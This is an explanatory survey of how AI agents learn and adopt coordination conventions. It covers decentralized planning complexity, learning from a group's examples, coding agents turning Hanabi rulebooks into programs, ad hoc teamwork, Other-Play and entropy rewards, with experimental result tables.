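Computer scientists classify problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. For planning, they ask whether any policy can earn a total reward of at least K within T steps. Earlier work had classified this problem for single agents, and Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013; originally from 2000) classified it for teams in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. Their results assume that T is smaller than the number of states.

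| Who acts | What they see | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | the whole state | P-complete |
| One agent | part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents with a shared reward | different parts of the state | NEXP-complete |

A computer can solve a problem in P in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and a problem in PSPACE with memory that grows polynomially. For problems in NEXP, even writing down and checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class.

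No polynomial-time method can solve every team problem, because P and NEXP are known to differ. Bernstein and colleagues could say only that the same was probably true for a single agent with partial information. The exact methods they knew for such an agent took exponential time, and they expected teams to need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

In a small example, two agents each receive one of two observations and then choose one of two actions, four times in a row. A policy has to cover 30 possible sequences of observations, so each agent has 2³⁰ policies, about a billion, and there are more than 10¹⁸ pairs of policies. An agent adopting a convention takes its partner's policy as fixed, so it can work backwards from its last choice, comparing two actions at each of the 170 possible histories of its own observations and actions. It can't do this when searching for the best convention,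 because the value of each action depends on the partner's policy, which is still undecided.

Bernstein and colleagues proved their result by turning a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle is to cover a large square grid with tiles, following rules about which tile goes in the corner and which tiles may be neighbours. In the team version, the environment picks two squares at random and tells each agent the position of one of them. Each agent then names a tile for its own square. The team loses a point if the agents name different tiles for the same square, put incompatible tiles on neighbouring squares, or name the wrong tile for the corner. They can be sure of losing no points only if both follow the same complete, valid tiling. Describing the two positions takes only 40 steps even when the grid has over a million squares.

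Finding a valid tiling is the hard part, and an established group has already done it. If your partner follows a valid tiling that you know, you only have to look up your square. If the partner's tiling has mistakes, you can still deal with your squares one at a time, because at most three of the partner's squares can conflict with any one of yours.

These are worst-case results, so some team problems may be easier. Teams trained to play Hanabi average over 24 points out of 25, although nobody has computed the best joint policy.

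### When the newcomer's problem is also large

Fixing the partners' policies leaves a single-agent problem, but it can still be large. If a partner's actions depend on everything it has seen, the newcomer has to keep track of everything the partner might have seen. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) gives the number of possible observation sequences as |Ω|ᵀ, where |Ω| is the number of different observations and T is the number of steps. With four observations and 20 steps, that is about a trillion sequences for one partner. So although the single-agent problem is in a lower complexity class, its size grows exponentially with the number of steps.

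The method in *Monte-Carlo Search for an Equilibrium in Dec-POMDPs* (2023) avoids this by giving each agent a *finite-state controller*, a small machine with a fixed number of memory states. The newcomer then has to track only the state of the environment, its partners' memory states and its own latest observation. With 100 environment states and one partner with ten memory states, there are 1,000 combinations for each observation, however long the game lasts.

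A newcomer also rarely has its partners' policies written out. It may have a few records of their behaviour, or a rulebook they are supposed to follow, and has to work out the rest.

### When no member can improve the team alone

A developer could try to solve the joint problem as a series of newcomer's problems, finding a best response for each member in turn until nobody can improve. Mahajan and Mannan call the result *person-by-person optimal*. Researchers who study team planning call the procedure Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies, and *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) describes its result as a Nash equilibrium that is only a local optimum.

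A joint policy π is optimal member by member if, for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

V(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ V(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ).

A joint policy π is optimal for the team if V(π) ≥ V(π′) for every other joint policy π′, including those that change several members' policies at once. Every team optimum is also optimal member by member, meaning that no member can raise the team's value by changing only their own policy, but the reverse isn't always true.

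The equilibrium in which nobody signals and nobody listens shows how large the difference can be. In a game from *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (2021), a sender receives one of two equally likely messages and chooses an action. One action earns 4 points, another earns 3 and a third earns nothing. A receiver sees the action and guesses the message, which earns a bonus if the guess is right. With a bonus of 10 points, the averages are:

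| Sender | Receiver | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| always takes the 4-point action | guesses at random | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| takes the 4-point action for one message and the 3-point action for the other | guesses at random | 3.5 + 5 = 8.5 |
| always takes the 4-point action | tries to read the action | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| takes the 4-point action for one message and the 3-point action for the other | reads the action | 3.5 + 10 = 13.5 |

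Agents that learn separately can easily end up in the top row. At the start, the receiver's guesses are no better than chance, so the sender learns to take the action with the highest reward. The receiver then has no signal to interpret, and the sender would lose half a point by starting to signal. If the bonus is below 1 point, this doesn't matter, because the top row is the best the team can do.

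Bard and colleagues warn that in Hanabi, independently trained agents have difficulty escaping an inferior convention once they share it. Learning programs normally explore by occasionally trying a different action, but a single unusual hint doesn't help when the partner hasn't learned what it means.

Players don't need a shared convention in chess or two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, a player can use its strategy from any equilibrium and have the same guaranteed minimum expected result against any opponent. Self-play is therefore a sound way to train for an unfamiliar opponent in Go, but not for an unfamiliar teammate, who may follow a different convention.

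In some teams, member-by-member improvement is enough to find the best joint plan. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) summarises a result by the economist Roy Radner for *static* teams, in which nobody's action affects what a teammate sees. If the function the team minimises is also convex in the team's decisions, and some technical conditions hold, a solution that no member can improve alone is the best for the whole team. Convexity means that a compromise between two plans is never worse than the average of the two. Choices between conventions usually lack this property. For example, driving down the middle of the road is worse than keeping to either side.

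The member-by-member approach can also shrink the developer's search. Mahajan and Mannan give the example of two devices sending packets over one channel, where a transmission fails if both send at once. Each device knows how many packets it has waiting, and packets arrive at the two devices independently. A device can choose its best response to any policy the other follows without remembering how many packets it had waiting earlier. The best joint policy doesn't need that information either, so the developer can search only policies that ignore it.

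### Why a better convention may not be worth adopting

Suppose you and a partner each choose A or B, and the custom in your group is B. The team's reward is:

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A | 10 | 0 |
| You choose B | 0 | 7 |

A developer who chose for both of you would pick A. But if your partner will follow the custom, your best response is B, and the team would lose 7 points if you alone switched to A.

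If your partner will also switch with probability p, switching earns 10p on average and keeping to B earns 7(1 − p). Switching is better only if

10p > 7(1 − p), or p > 7/17 ≈ 0.41.

You and a partner can both know that A is better and still be right to choose B, because switching makes sense only if each of you expects the other to switch. An announcement that you both hear and trust solves the problem. In a large group whose members meet at random, individuals do better by switching to A once about 41% of the group already choose it.

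Repeated play makes it easier to lead by example. If your partner sees you choose A and copies you from the next round onwards, you lose 7 points once and then gain 3 a round, so you come out ahead if at least three more rounds follow. If your partner instead thinks you made a mistake and keeps choosing B, you lose 7 points every time you choose A.

An agent trained by self-play would probably choose A when it joined this group. With an untrained partner that chooses at random, A earns 5 points on average and B earns 3.5, so training pushes both copies towards A. The agent would then earn nothing with the group, even though it had found the better solution. A hat code in Hanabi has the same drawback. It works extremely well when the whole team uses it, but a player who used one alone would only confuse the others.

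### Learning a group's convention from a few examples

*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) studies how to prepare an agent to join an existing group. The agent can practise in a simulation of the task, but not with the group. It also has a small set of examples, each recording a situation and what a group member did in it.

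The examples are too few to copy a whole policy from, because most situations don't appear in them. Self-play covers every situation but may settle on a convention the group doesn't use. Lerer and Peysakhovich combine the two by assuming that the group's convention is an equilibrium. There are far fewer equilibria than policies, so a few examples may be enough to tell which one the group follows. In the game above, seeing someone choose B once would be enough.

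Ideally, the agent would find the equilibrium that makes the examples most likely, but this takes too long in a large game. Observationally augmented self-play, or OSP, instead trains copies of the agent together to maximise

expected reward + λ × Σ log πᵢ(a | s),

where the sum runs over the examples and λ sets their weight. The logarithm is 0 if the agent would certainly have done what the group member did, and falls steeply as that becomes less likely. With λ at 1, as in the experiments, an example costs the agent about 0.1 if it would have done the same with probability 0.9, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

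Lerer and Peysakhovich explain why examples of a group's behaviour should help an agent learn its convention by analysing a simpler learning process, in which two players take turns switching to their best response. The convention the players reach depends on their starting policies. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that starting from policies that agree with the examples never makes the players less likely to reach the group's convention, and that some examples make them more likely to reach it. The proof assumes that when one player's behaviour moves closer to a convention, the other player's best response does too.

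In that analysis, the examples affect only where learning starts. Requiring the agents to follow the examples throughout training could create conventions that don't exist in the real game. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If training forces one of them always to choose A, the other four can settle on B and have no reason to change. A designer can avoid this by gradually reducing λ to zero during training, though a constant λ caused no visible problems in the experiments.

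The researchers tried OSP in three simulated games:

- **Traffic.** Ten agents crossed a grid to reach their goals and lost points for collisions. In 20 self-play runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. The researchers then placed one new agent among nine that had already trained together. Twenty examples, two from each of the ten positions, were enough for OSP to learn the right side of the road. Copying the same examples without self-play did not produce a competent driver.
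- **Language.** A speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal and sent one of 20 symbols to a listener, who had to go there. This allows at least 6,840 incompatible languages. A new speaker could learn the language by copying alone, since it only had to match three landmarks with three symbols. A new listener also had to learn how to move, so copying failed badly, but OSP succeeded with relatively few examples.
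- **Hunting.** Two agents could collect plants worth 1 point, or earn 5 points each by stepping on a stag at the same moment. An agent that reached the stag alone got nothing. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt together. To get a hunting partner, the researchers trained one with different rewards. With a moderate number of examples of its play, OSP often learned to hunt.

In the hunting game, the newcomers scored higher with their partner than pairs of agents that had trained together from the start did. Ordinary self-play fails there because hunting is worthless until the partner hunts too, so agents learn to collect plants first. The newcomers learned a good convention from the examples that they were very unlikely to find on their own.

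All the groups in these experiments were trained agents with stable conventions. Real groups may be less consistent, and if they don't follow an equilibrium, the assumption that makes a few examples sufficient no longer holds.

### Using examples without their causes

OSP requires data on both what someone did and the situation they were in. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020) argue in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* that the situation is often hard to record. A French driver in England can see that everybody keeps left without knowing what each driver has just seen in the mirror. Their method, adversarial self-play, keeps OSP's two terms and adds a third for actions observed without their situations. A second network, the adversary, is trained to distinguish the agent's actions from the group's, and the agent earns a reward when the adversary mistakes its actions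 for the group's.

This pushes the agent to use each action about as often as the group does, which rules out many policies. Suppose there are six equally likely situations and three actions, which gives 3⁶ = 729 deterministic policies. If the group uses each action equally often, only 90 remain. If it uses one action in four situations and each of the other two in one situation, only 30 remain. But the agent can't tell from the frequencies alone which action belongs to which situation, so it still needs some complete examples.

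The experiments followed this pattern. In a game where a speaker directed an agent to a target, the adversary gave no advantage with zero or one complete examples, but a clear advantage over OSP with two, three or four. In another test, a network had to learn another network's code for images of handwritten digits. With the adversary alone, it arranged its codes in similar clusters but attached them to the wrong digits, and eight complete examples corrected this. In each of the three domains, the method did as well with some number of examples as others did with twice that number.

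The adversary can also do harm when the agent has seen too few of the group's actions, because the agent then learns to use only those, even where they are bad choices. Tucker and colleagues say this is easy to notice, because the agent fools the adversary while its own score falls.

Researchers now combine practice and imitation in work on self-driving cars. *SPACeR* (2025) trains simulated drivers by self-play and rewards them for driving as a large model of human traffic predicts. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that is closer to OSP and uses just 30 minutes of recorded human driving, 2,500 times less than comparable methods that rely on imitation. The trained policies could coordinate with human drivers in recordings not used in training. This is weaker evidence than a test in real traffic,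 since drivers in a recording can't react to the car.

### Learning a convention from written rules

People often teach conventions by explaining them. In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues tested whether AI systems could learn Hanabi conventions this way, using H-Group's published Level 1 rules for beginners.

They used *coding agents*, which are language models connected to tools for writing and running programs. Each agent had up to two hours to write a program that plays Hanabi, test it in games with itself and improve it. The agents had no access to the internet or to programs from other runs. The finished program then played without help from the language model. Some agents received the H-Group rules with worked examples, while others received only the rules of the game. All had instructions to aim for a high score with independently written partners, but they had no way to measure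 that score.

The main test partner was the Will-Hanabi bot, which volunteers wrote to follow H-Group's conventions. It averages 21.05 points with a copy of itself. The researchers also used bots trained on human games. These are the average scores with two players:

| Agents | With a copy of itself | With the Will-Hanabi bot | With bots trained on human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained by self-play | 24.53 | 3.96 | 13.60 |
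| The same, with more randomness in training | 24.48 | 4.41 | 11.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no rules | 21.93 | 7.42 | 15.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with rules | 18.59 | 18.54 | 16.92 |
| Claude Opus 5, no rules | 20.00 | 12.38 | 18.60 |
| Claude Opus 5, with rules | 20.05 | 18.21 | 17.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no rules | 19.69 | 12.09 | 17.02 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with rules | 21.53 | 19.98 | 17.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no rules | 20.55 | 14.87 | 19.34 |
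| Claude Fable 5.1, with rules | 21.81 | 20.25 | 18.17 |

The networks trained by self-play score highest in the table when paired with themselves and lowest when paired with the Will-Hanabi bot. Those trained with more randomness also average 24.43 with partners from other training runs, so they share a convention, but it isn't the bot's. Their scores resemble the rewards in the A and B game: about 24.5 if both players use the networks' convention, 21 if both use the bot's, and 4 if they differ. With these rewards, a player using the bot's convention would gain on average from switching to the stronger one only if the chance that its partner was also switching was above about 45%.

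With the written rules, the programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 20.25 with the bot, less than a point below the bot's score with a copy of itself. The rules raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score with the bot by eleven points but lowered its score with a copy of itself by more than three.

The agents that received no rules already had some knowledge of them. When Chirra and colleagues tested four language models on the H-Group conventions, the models earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling the rules from memory, but only 42% to 75% for applying them to example positions. This may partly explain why Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 with the bot even without the rules. The improvement to 20.25 therefore measures the value of having the rules at hand, which is probably less than the value of knowing them at all.

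### Turning the rules into a program

One program by GPT-6 Astra shows what following the rules involves. When a hint focuses on a player's chop, the card due to be discarded next, the program treats both of H-Group's meanings (play or save) as possible and combines them with the hint's literal content. If neither meaning fits, it checks whether the player should first play another card that has already received a hint. For example, a hint about a red 3 may be a request to play the red 2 first.

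The program also checks its conclusions by modeling what its partner believes. It can see the partner's cards, so it can detect when a belief it has attributed to the partner is impossible. When that happens, it drops the conventional reading and goes back to the literal content of the hints.

Weaker language models could not turn the rules into good programs. GPT-5.6 Luna's programs averaged 13.82 points with their own copies when written without the rules and 1.54 when written with them, and the rules did not improve their scores with the Will-Hanabi bot. With the rules, Claude Sonnet 5's programs fell from 16.80 to 11.47 with their own copies but rose from 6.02 to 12.79 with the bot. A partly working version of a convention can therefore help an agent play with partners who use it while making the agent play worse with copies of itself.

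With the rules, the programs also used the finesse. Chirra and colleagues counted the simplest kind in three-player games, where a chance to use it came up on about 0.4% of turns. Teams running GPT-6 Astra's programs completed it on 32% of those chances with the rules and never without them. The Will-Hanabi bot completed it on 48%, and networks trained by self-play never did.

### Combining written rules with self-play

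Even with the rules, the coding agents' programs scored roughly three to six points lower when paired with their own copies than the trained networks did. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that updates beliefs over a long game. A network with memory can learn to do this from billions of moves of practice, but it can't read written rules. The researchers therefore trained a network by self-play and added a penalty, with a weight of 0.2, for giving a low probability to the move the coding agent's program would have made. This objective is almost the same as in observationally augmented self-play, except that the program can supply an example for every situation the network meets, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich had only a fixed set.

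| Source of the program | With a copy of itself | With the Will-Hanabi bot | With bots trained on human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 21.97 | 21.75 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 24.31 | 21.69 | 20.98 |

Paired with copies of themselves, these hybrids score nearly as high as the best networks, and they score higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot does with itself. A newcomer can therefore adopt a convention by reading and giving signals as its current users do, and still choose better moves where the convention leaves a choice. The high scores also suggest that the H-Group conventions do not themselves limit a team to about 21 points, though the penalty is mild enough that the hybrids may have departed from the written rules in places.

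The hybrids' advantage over the plain programs disappears in larger teams. With three players, the hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra averaged 22.91 in teams with the bot, and the program it had learned from averaged 22.72. With five players, the hybrid averaged 20.03 and the program 20.91. The additional self-play may have led the hybrid to develop habits that work better with its own copies than with the bot.

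Results were mixed with the bots trained on more than 147,000 human games. The rules raised the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra by about a point each, and lowered those of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 by about the same amount. The two gains are small compared with the variation between those models' runs without the rules, but the drop for Claude Opus 5 is about as large as the variation between its runs. The humans in the training games may have used other conventions, or applied H-Group's more loosely than the Will-Hanabi bot does. A newcomer benefits most from a rulebook when its partners follow the rules, and an agent usually can't know beforehand whether a stranger will.

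## What can an agent do when it does not know its partner's convention?

In *ad hoc teamwork*, a single agent must cooperate well with partners it has never met and could not make agreements with, including people and badly written programs. The closely related problem of zero-shot coordination instead evaluates a method by whether agents that separate teams build with it can work together.

The agent's options depend on what it can assume about its partner. It may know that the partner follows one of a few conventions, or have records of how similar partners usually play. If it knows less, it can avoid signals that a stranger would have no reason to understand, or try to establish a convention during the game.

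### Working out which convention the partner follows

An agent with a list of candidate policies can treat its partner's policy as another hidden fact and use Bayes' rule to infer it. Each action the partner takes raises the probability of the policies that would have chosen it.

Suppose your teammate follows either the convention from the invented example (hint a playable card with probability 0.8 and an unplayable one with probability 0.05) or its reverse, and you think the two are equally likely. Your teammate hints a card that you had given a 0.3 probability of being playable. That probability stays at 0.3, because averaged over the two conventions, a playable card is as likely to be hinted as an unplayable one. But if the card later turns out to be playable, the odds that your teammate follows the first convention rise from even to 16 to 1.

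The agent can then respond to the most likely policy as if it were certain, or weigh all the policies by their probabilities. Suppose you are 70% sure that your partner follows the usual convention when the next hint comes. If you ignore the other 30%, you will think the card is playable with probability 0.87 and play it. If you account for both conventions, the probability is only 0.47. With the earlier payoffs of 1 point for a success and −2 for a failure, playing the card would lose 0.58 points on average, so keeping it is better.

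Zand, Parker-Holder and Roberts (2022), in *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination*, chose the simpler option of responding to the likeliest policy. In Hanabi, their agent has to guess its own hand as well as the partner's policy, and each guess depends on the other. On each turn it therefore alternates between them:

1. Taking its current guess about the partner's policy as correct, it draws a possible hand for itself, favouring hands that would explain the partner's last action.
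2. Taking that hand as correct, it draws a policy from the list, favouring those that would have chosen the action.
3. It adopts the policy it has drawn most often so far as its new guess, and plays the response prepared for that policy.

Statisticians call this kind of alternation *Gibbs sampling*. The agent also rules out any policy that would almost never have taken an action the agent has seen. Zand and colleagues used a copy of the partner's supposed policy as the prepared response. This is a reasonable choice for most programs but not always the best one. Holmesbot, one of their hand-written bots, averaged 15.76 with a copy of itself and about 17.5 with a different bot.

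They tested the method on seven two-player Hanabi programs, three of them learned and four hand-written. These are the average scores over the seven partners:

| How the agent chose its policy | Partner's policy on the list | Partner's policy not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed policy, picked at random | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Adapting within a single game | 18.1 | 11.6 |
| Adapting, after four games together | – | 14.4 |
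| The best fixed policy for each partner | 19.9 | 15.6 |

When the partner's policy was on the list, the agent achieved most of the score it could have reached if it had known that policy from the start. It sometimes confused Holmesbot with a similar program, Valuebot, but this did little harm because the two work well together.

A partner whose policy isn't on the list is harder to handle. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the candidates, so one of them always ranks highest even if none is right. In these experiments, the agent usually settled on the candidate that worked best with the partner, and it had often done so even in games that ended with a score of zero. In those games, the available candidates limited the score, and better inference would not have helped. Zand and colleagues also note that the method adds nothing with a partner who plays at random, and that it assumes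 the partner's policy does not change.

### Learning how a population plays

A designer cannot list every human Hanabi player's policy, but can collect human games and build an agent that suits the typical player. The usual method is to train one network to imitate the players, then a second as a best response to the first. However, the second network learns to exploit mistakes in the imitation. One such agent averaged 23.19 points with the imitation network but only 16.73 with 56 real people.

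Hu and colleagues tried to prevent this with the human-regularised search described earlier, which penalises moves that people rarely make. The agent therefore tends to follow human custom unless it estimates that another move is much better. The search uses the formula from mirror descent search, with a human-like reference policy in place of the blueprint and 1/λ in place of the step size η, so a larger λ means a stronger penalty. Suppose people take one action 90% of the time and another 10%. With λ = 2, an estimated advantage of half a point raises the second action's probability only to 12%, but an advantage of five points raises it to 58%.

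The researchers used this idea three times:

1. They generated games between simulated people of different strengths by varying λ, and trained a network to imitate them all. A weaker penalty gives a stronger but less typical player.
2. They trained a response to this network, with a small penalty for moves that real people rarely make.
3. During a game, the agent searches again before each move, keeping close to its trained response unless that would be a serious mistake. This protects it in situations that never arose in training.

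The 56 testers came from online forums and advertisements. Each played one game with a human expert, one with the ordinary best-response agent and one with the new agent, in random order and without knowing which was which. The experts had all played for more than 500 hours.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With the human-regularised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
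| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Experts did very well with each other, probably because most of them follow one of a few published systems, but they did poorly with beginners. Both agents averaged higher scores than the human experts across the whole group. But with only one game per pairing, the standard errors are 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the agents' lead over the experts is uncertain, and the difference between the two agents could easily be due to chance.

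In a second experiment, experts played up to 20 games each, alternating between the agents and knowing which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.23 points with the human-regularised agent, with perfect scores in 32% of games, and 21.21 points with the other, with perfect scores in 23%. Neither the difference in average score (p = 0.097) nor the difference in perfect scores (p = 0.058) is statistically significant at the usual threshold. Both averages are well above what experts scored with the same agents in a single game, perhaps because the experts had time to learn how the agents played.

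This approach needs many human games, about 240,000 in this case. A designer without them can simulate a population of partners instead. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) put many simulated partners into one network. The partners share most of the network and are rewarded for acting differently from one another. In a simple game where two players each choose from 50 options, agents trained with only two such partners did poorly with partners they had not met, and a larger population helped considerably.

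But it is hard to find one policy that suits a varied population. Zand and colleagues trained a single network with all seven of their Hanabi programs, though they did not explore this approach in detail. When paired with the Rainbow agent, the network averaged 4.28 points, compared with 19.98 for the agent that identified its partner.

### Avoiding arbitrary choices

An agent that knows nothing about its partners can still recognise that some conventions are arbitrary. The five colours in Hanabi can be relabelled in any of 120 ways without changing the game. The rule "blue means play the leftmost card" therefore works exactly as well with red, and an unfamiliar partner has no reason to prefer either version.

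*Other-Play* trains an agent so that such rules don't pay. In each training game, the program randomly relabels the things that the game treats alike, separately for each player. If one player hints blue, the other may see the hint as red, so a code that depends on particular colours fails most of the time. In symbols, the agents maximise the average of

V(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂)),

where φ₁ and φ₂ are random relabellings and V is the team's expected score.

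Forkel and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players choose at the same moment and both receive the reward shown:

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You choose A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **You choose B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **You choose C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary self-play settles by chance on one of the two solutions worth 2 points. Agents paired from different runs therefore score 2 half the time and −2 the other half, an average of 0. Under Other-Play, a pair that always chooses A also averages 0 in training, because the relabelling turns one player's A into a B half the time. C is the same under every relabelling and always earns 1 point, so agents in every run learn to choose it.

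This is how Other-Play achieved the large cross-play gain in Hanabi described earlier, with almost no loss in self-play performance. In the nine-card version of Yokai, it averages 4.8 in cross-play, compared with 1.6 for ordinary self-play.

Other-Play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries in advance. They are easy to identify for the colours of a card game but can be hard to identify elsewhere, and the existing method for learning symmetries finds only approximate ones and may miss some. Relabelling also doesn't settle every convention. In Hanabi, colours can be swapped with each other but not with ranks, so two teams trained with Other-Play could still give colour hints and rank hints opposite meanings.

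### Rewarding randomness during training

Forkel and colleagues found that a much simpler change can have a similar effect, without a list of symmetries. Many learning programs already add a small reward for *entropy*, a measure of how random an agent's choices are:

entropy = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

The entropy of an agent's policy is highest when all actions are equally likely. A reward for entropy normally just keeps the agent exploring, but a larger one also stops it from settling on an arbitrary convention.

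In the game with options A, B and C, suppose one player happens to choose A slightly more often than B. This makes A slightly better for the partner, who starts to choose it more often too, and the two drift towards "always A". The entropy reward pushes both back towards equal probabilities. If it is strong enough, the drift never starts. A and B then stay equally likely, so their payoffs tend to cancel out, and C becomes the best choice. After training, the designer removes the remaining randomness by having each player always take its most probable action.

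Forkel and colleagues proved that every game of this kind has a threshold above which training always leads to the same joint policy, whatever the starting point, and that this policy treats interchangeable actions alike. In Hanabi they compared a typical weight for the entropy reward, 0.01, with 0.05 (0.08 for five players):

| Players | Typical weight: self-play | Typical weight: cross-play | High weight: self-play | High weight: cross-play |
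|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The theorem covers only exact, continuous learning with a separate set of probabilities for every possible history. The researchers originally claimed that it also covered learning in noisy steps, which is how real programs learn, but they found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim.

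In some games the threshold is also too high to be useful. In one version of the cat-and-dog game, removing the barrier loses the team 8 points, but the team still nets 2 points if Bob then names the pet he sees, compared with 1 point for ending the game. An entropy reward strong enough to rule out an arbitrary code for the light also makes Bob's answers so random that Alice can't rely on him, so she learns to end the game. In Yokai, Forkel and colleagues could close the gap between self-play and cross-play only with a weight so high that the agents learned almost nothing.

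The agents also become compatible only with similarly trained agents. In the previous section's results, they did badly with bots trained on human games.

### Forming a convention during play

An agent that refuses to use arbitrary signals will fail at tasks where those are the only signals available. *Overcooked V2*, a cooking game, includes some tasks like this. One player can see which dish the customer wants, and the other often can't. Serving the right dish earns 20 points, and serving the wrong one loses 20.

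The game's standard tests use six kitchen layouts, two for each way of passing on the order. In the "grounded" layouts, the informed player can give up 5 points to press a button that displays the recipe. In the "demonstration" layouts, it can put the first ingredient in a shared pot, and the partner can see what to add. In the "test-time" layouts, it can only use signals with no fixed meaning, such as where it stands or what it leaves on a counter, and the pair has to learn what the signals mean from the results of each delivery.

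In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues tested programs written by coding agents on these layouts, without giving them any written conventions. Each run received differently worded instructions. All of them asked for a program that would work with independently written partners, and warned against private conventions. These are the average cross-play scores within each method:

| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Other-Play | Best of six earlier methods | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
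|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | −55 | 4 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | −12 | −9 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Demonstration, simple | 36 | 47 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 40 | 62 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Test-time, simple | −81 | −3 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | −30 | −11 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

In the simple test-time layout, the self-play networks average 145 points with their training partners, but with unfamiliar partners they serve so many wrong dishes that the score is negative. Three of the six earlier methods train with a population of varied partners, but these rarely do much better.

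Some of the programs for the test-time layouts can repair a misunderstanding. In one written by GPT-6 Astra, the informed player leaves a marker on a counter and watches which ingredient the cook puts in the pot. It reuses markers that worked and tries a different one if the pot stays empty. If the cook starts responding differently to a marker, the player discards what it has learned and starts over. When the same program plays the cook, it watches for corrections. A new signal just after a delivery probably means a new order, but a change long after the last delivery, with food already in the pot, suggests that the cook is making the wrong dish. In that case, the cook revises what it thinks the signal means and can put the unwanted dish aside.

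Another GPT-6 Astra program plans for several possible partners instead of only the most likely one. It assigns probabilities to the ways the cook might interpret each arrangement of markers. It scores each interpretation 1 if it leads to the right dish, −1 for the wrong dish and −0.25 for no response, then picks the arrangement with the highest probability-weighted average. A program by Claude Fable 5.1 takes a similar approach as the cook, weighing 17 explanations of its partner's behaviour. One of them is that the partner isn't signalling at all, so the cook can reject the others when none of them fits well.

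If both players change their codes at once, the codes can remain mismatched, like the choices of Boutilier's Ann and Ben when both switch sides. Some of the programs have rules that make this less likely. The second GPT-6 Astra program normally waits until the pot is full before it corrects a message. A Claude Fable 5.1 program switches signals only if the pot has stayed empty for 20 steps or the cook has added the wrong ingredient, and at most four times a game. While developing a program for this layout, Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote several alternative partners to test it with. The program never learned to work with the one that signalled by the number of markers.

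In Yokai, players look privately at face-down cards and move them, trying to bring each colour together. One of GPT-6 Astra's programs uses its partner's moves as evidence of the cards' colours. If the partner has seen two cards and puts them side by side, the program treats them as matching for the moment and gives priority to looking at the card that was moved. In the nine-card game, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 7.3 in cross-play and Claude Fable 5.1's averaged 7.0, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play. In a version that tests memory, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 6.5 and Claude Fable 5.1's averaged 6.9, while Other-Play scored almost nothing. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in that version over 25 games.

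The code does contain mechanisms for adapting to a partner, but the scores don't show how often the programs needed them, because two programs that begin with the same signal will succeed without adapting.

### Does shared training supply the convention?

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may already agree on which signals are natural. If so, the models that write the programs have more in common than two separately trained networks do. Hui and colleagues raise a similar concern about cross-play in general. They note that agents from one algorithm may share implicit knowledge, so good scores when they play with each other are weak evidence that they can work with agents from other algorithms.

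Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that slightly older models coordinate badly. In the cat-and-dog game, Alice can guarantee 5 points by removing the barrier, but pairs of different models averaged well below that. Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any code for the light was arbitrary, then chose "on means cat" as the usual one, but GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on means dog" the natural convention.

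Even copies of one model did not reliably share a code. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. Otherwise, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. The model behaved as though it and its copy would find the same code natural, but it had no consistent code.

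In another small game, shared training did help. Players had to match letters with numbers, and programs written by different models nearly all paired A with 1 and C with 2, so cross-play was almost perfect. The light's two states have no such obvious order. Many programs put "on" before "off", pairing "on" with the cat, but others numbered off as 0 and on as 1, pairing "off" with the cat. A German description would reverse the order of the animals, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

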